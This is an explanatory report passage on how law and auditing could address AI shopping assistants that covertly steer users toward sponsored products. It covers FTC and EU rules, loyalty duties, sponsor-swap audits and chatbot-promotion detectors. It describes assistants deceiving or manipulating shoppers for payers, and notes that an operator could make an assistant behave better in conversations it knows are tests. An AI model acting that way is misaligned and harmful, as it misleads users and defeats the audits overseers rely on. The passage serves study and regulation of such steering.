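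There is no publicly documented case of a widely used assistant secretly arguing for products because someone paid. Qiu and Mei found no public documentation of a working system that auctions space inside an answer. In December 2025, Search Engine Land's *OpenAI discusses an ad-driven strategy centered on ChatGPT scale and media partnerships* described early discussions at OpenAI about placing ads within or beside answers, but OpenAI later put its ads below them.

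Pouryousef and colleagues found undisclosed ads in tools for AI agents, which is the closest documented problem. There are no known cases among the shopping assistants themselves, but that is only weak reassurance, because people in the experiments often didn't notice they were being steered.

### United States law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decision. The FTC does not have to prove intent. Failing to disclose a payment behind seemingly independent advice would probably be deceptive, even if every statement about the product were true.

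In 2020 LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, agreed to pay $350,000 to settle FTC allegations that it had sold higher positions in rankings it called objective. By the same reasoning, if OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence answers is false, the FTC could bring a case against the company. FTC staff also wrote in non-binding guidance in 2023 that people should know when an AI is steering them towards a product because of a commercial relationship.

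The FTC would have a harder case if the seller disclosed the sponsor and the sales pitch was true but one-sided. It could call the practice unfair, but it would have to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. Investors in the fund experiment lost only pennies and could have compared the fees themselves. Small losses can count as substantial if they affect enough people, but a company could still argue that customers had all the information they needed.

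The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice unless the company broke a specific rule or order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also removed the agency's most direct way of recovering consumers' money through the courts.

California bans passing off a bot as a person to sell something, and Maine requires businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot they could mistake for a person. Both laws are about disclosing that the adviser is a machine, so a shop can comply without revealing who pays for its recommendations.

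### European Union law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always illegal. One is showing search results without clearly disclosing that someone paid for a product's higher ranking. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology the trader uses to present them. This suggests that the ban covers a chatbot that mentions a sponsored product first without clearly disclosing the payment, although courts might have to decide whether the chatbot's answer is a search result. The directive also bans inventing a time limit to rush a customer.

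Zac and Gal argue that consumer law is poorly suited to chatbots that steer shoppers, because it focuses on false claims, omissions and recognisable advertising rather than on which products an assistant shows or the tone it uses. But the directive also covers a factually correct presentation that deceives the average consumer into a purchase they would not otherwise have made. A regulator could use this provision against an assistant that warns about every product except the sponsored one. The case would be hard to prove, because the regulator would have to show that the overall presentation was misleading and not just enthusiastic.

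The EU AI Act sets a higher bar. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans an AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision;
- it leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made;
- it causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

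The same article also bans systems that distort behaviour by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again if significant harm is likely. Companies that break these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to Recital 29, which helps courts interpret the article, common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

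The covert chatbot in the eBook experiment probably used deceptive techniques, but choosing a different novel is hardly a significant harm. An assistant that pushed payday loans on people who had just described their debts would be much more likely to break the ban, because the harm could be large and the assistant would exploit their economic situation. Ordinary shopping advice will mostly fall under consumer law instead.

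### Proposed laws

In its 2026 work programme, the European Commission planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of the year. The act is meant to address manipulative design and unfair personalisation online. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it, so it could not bind shopping assistants for some time.

In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers for harm caused by defective AI systems. A buyer who lost a few dollars on a vacuum cleaner would have little reason to sue, so the bill would probably do more to address serious harm than the everyday steering of shoppers.

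### Labels, separation and loyalty

Regulators can require labels cheaply and check them easily, but the experiments with books and funds found no clear drop in the chatbots' influence when people knew about a commercial interest. A label stating what the payment bought, such as "This brand paid for our assistant to recommend it", would help more than the word "Sponsored", because readers would learn that the payment affected the advice itself.

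Separating recommendations from sales deals with the problem more directly. If the model that writes the answer has no information about sponsors, payment cannot lead it to praise their products. The placement results suggest this would prevent most of the influence measured in the eBook experiment, although the operator could still favour sponsors when retrieving products. OpenAI says it separates recommendations from sales for ChatGPT's ads.

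A retailer can't completely separate its assistant's recommendations from its revenue, because it profits from whatever the assistant sells. It could still keep information about profit margins and advertising payments from the systems that choose and describe products. Qiu and Mei note that a platform that favours its own products without being paid to by outsiders raises questions for competition law, while paid promotion mainly calls for disclosure. Requiring labels for paid ads would therefore do little about an assistant that favours the shop's own brand.

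Zac and Gal suggest considering duties like those of a lawyer or trustee, which would require AI intermediaries to act in the interests of users rather than advertisers or platforms. Such a duty would forbid conflicted advice rather than just require a label on it. It would also cover truthful but selective descriptions, which the law on deception handles badly.

The weakness of a duty of loyalty is that people's interests are hard to define. A loyal assistant would not recommend a flight that costs twice as much for a similar journey, but two honest advisers could disagree about which novel a reader would prefer. A strict duty might also lead some operators to stop giving advice, and the theory of commissions suggests that advisers can put less effort into finding a good match when they have no stake in the sale. The duty would probably work best for products that regulators can compare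 objectively, such as index funds or loans.

### Audits

Regulators can test both separation and loyalty by changing the sponsor while keeping everything else the same. Suppose an assistant recommends a vacuum cleaner in 20% of 1,000 test conversations when nobody sponsors it and in 31% when its maker does. The payment has raised the recommendation rate by 11 percentage points, regardless of the instructions in the system prompt. The test would even detect promotion that works through the model's word probabilities.

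Outsiders usually can't switch a sponsor on and off, so the operator would have to run the test or let an auditor do it. An operator that knew which conversations were tests could make the assistant behave better in them. Auditors could reduce this risk by testing a random sample of real requests, with personal details removed.

Audits have to measure what an assistant emphasises as well as which products it names. Qiu and Mei warn that influence becomes harder to detect as it moves from mentioning a product to framing a whole category, to redirecting what the user does next and to shaping long-term preferences. An assistant that always stressed suction over noise could help a maker of loud, powerful vacuum cleaners without naming the brand.

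### Automatic detection of hidden promotion

Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025), in *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, tested whether software can recognise a sales attempt. They used a language model to generate 630 conversations between chatbots and users. In a third of them the user asked for a recommendation, in a third the chatbot brought up a product unasked, and in the rest it recommended nothing. Two people checked the labels and corrected or regenerated conversations that did not fit them.

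| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with one example of each type | 86.4% |
| Small model trained on the conversations | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 without examples | 76.9% |
| GPT-4 without examples | 65.4% |

Guessing would be right a third of the time. The small model takes up only about 400 megabytes, so it could run on a user's phone without sending private conversations to anyone. This advantage over GPT-4 may justify the lower accuracy.

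These accuracies would still produce many false alarms in a shop where hidden promotion was rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations contain it, and a detector correctly classifies 86.4% of conversations of each kind. It would flag about 86 of the 100 but also about 1,346 of the other 9,900, so only 6% of its warnings would be correct. A shopper would receive a false warning in about one of every seven conversations and would soon ignore the detector. An auditor could still use it to compare companies, since an unusually high share of flagged conversations would be a reason to investigate.

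The detector also looks for promotion the customer didn't request, whether or not anyone paid for it. Everyone in the eBook experiment had asked for recommendations, so even a perfect detector would have classified the persuading chatbot's sales pitches as solicited. An honest assistant that reminded a customer to buy vacuum bags would trigger a warning. The simulated conversations were all in English and may be easier to classify than real ones, where a sponsor would have a reason to hide the promotion better.

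Other detectors analyse the wording. Zac and Gal report that a neutral language model detected manipulative framing in their clothing experiment with moderate accuracy. Qiu and Mei cite research in which trained models identified ads inserted into generated answers with few errors, but point out that this evidence doesn't extend to subtler framing. A detector that analyses only the assistant's words in one conversation can't be used to determine whether the assistant criticised a rival's vacuum cleaner because it was bad or because the rival hadn't paid.
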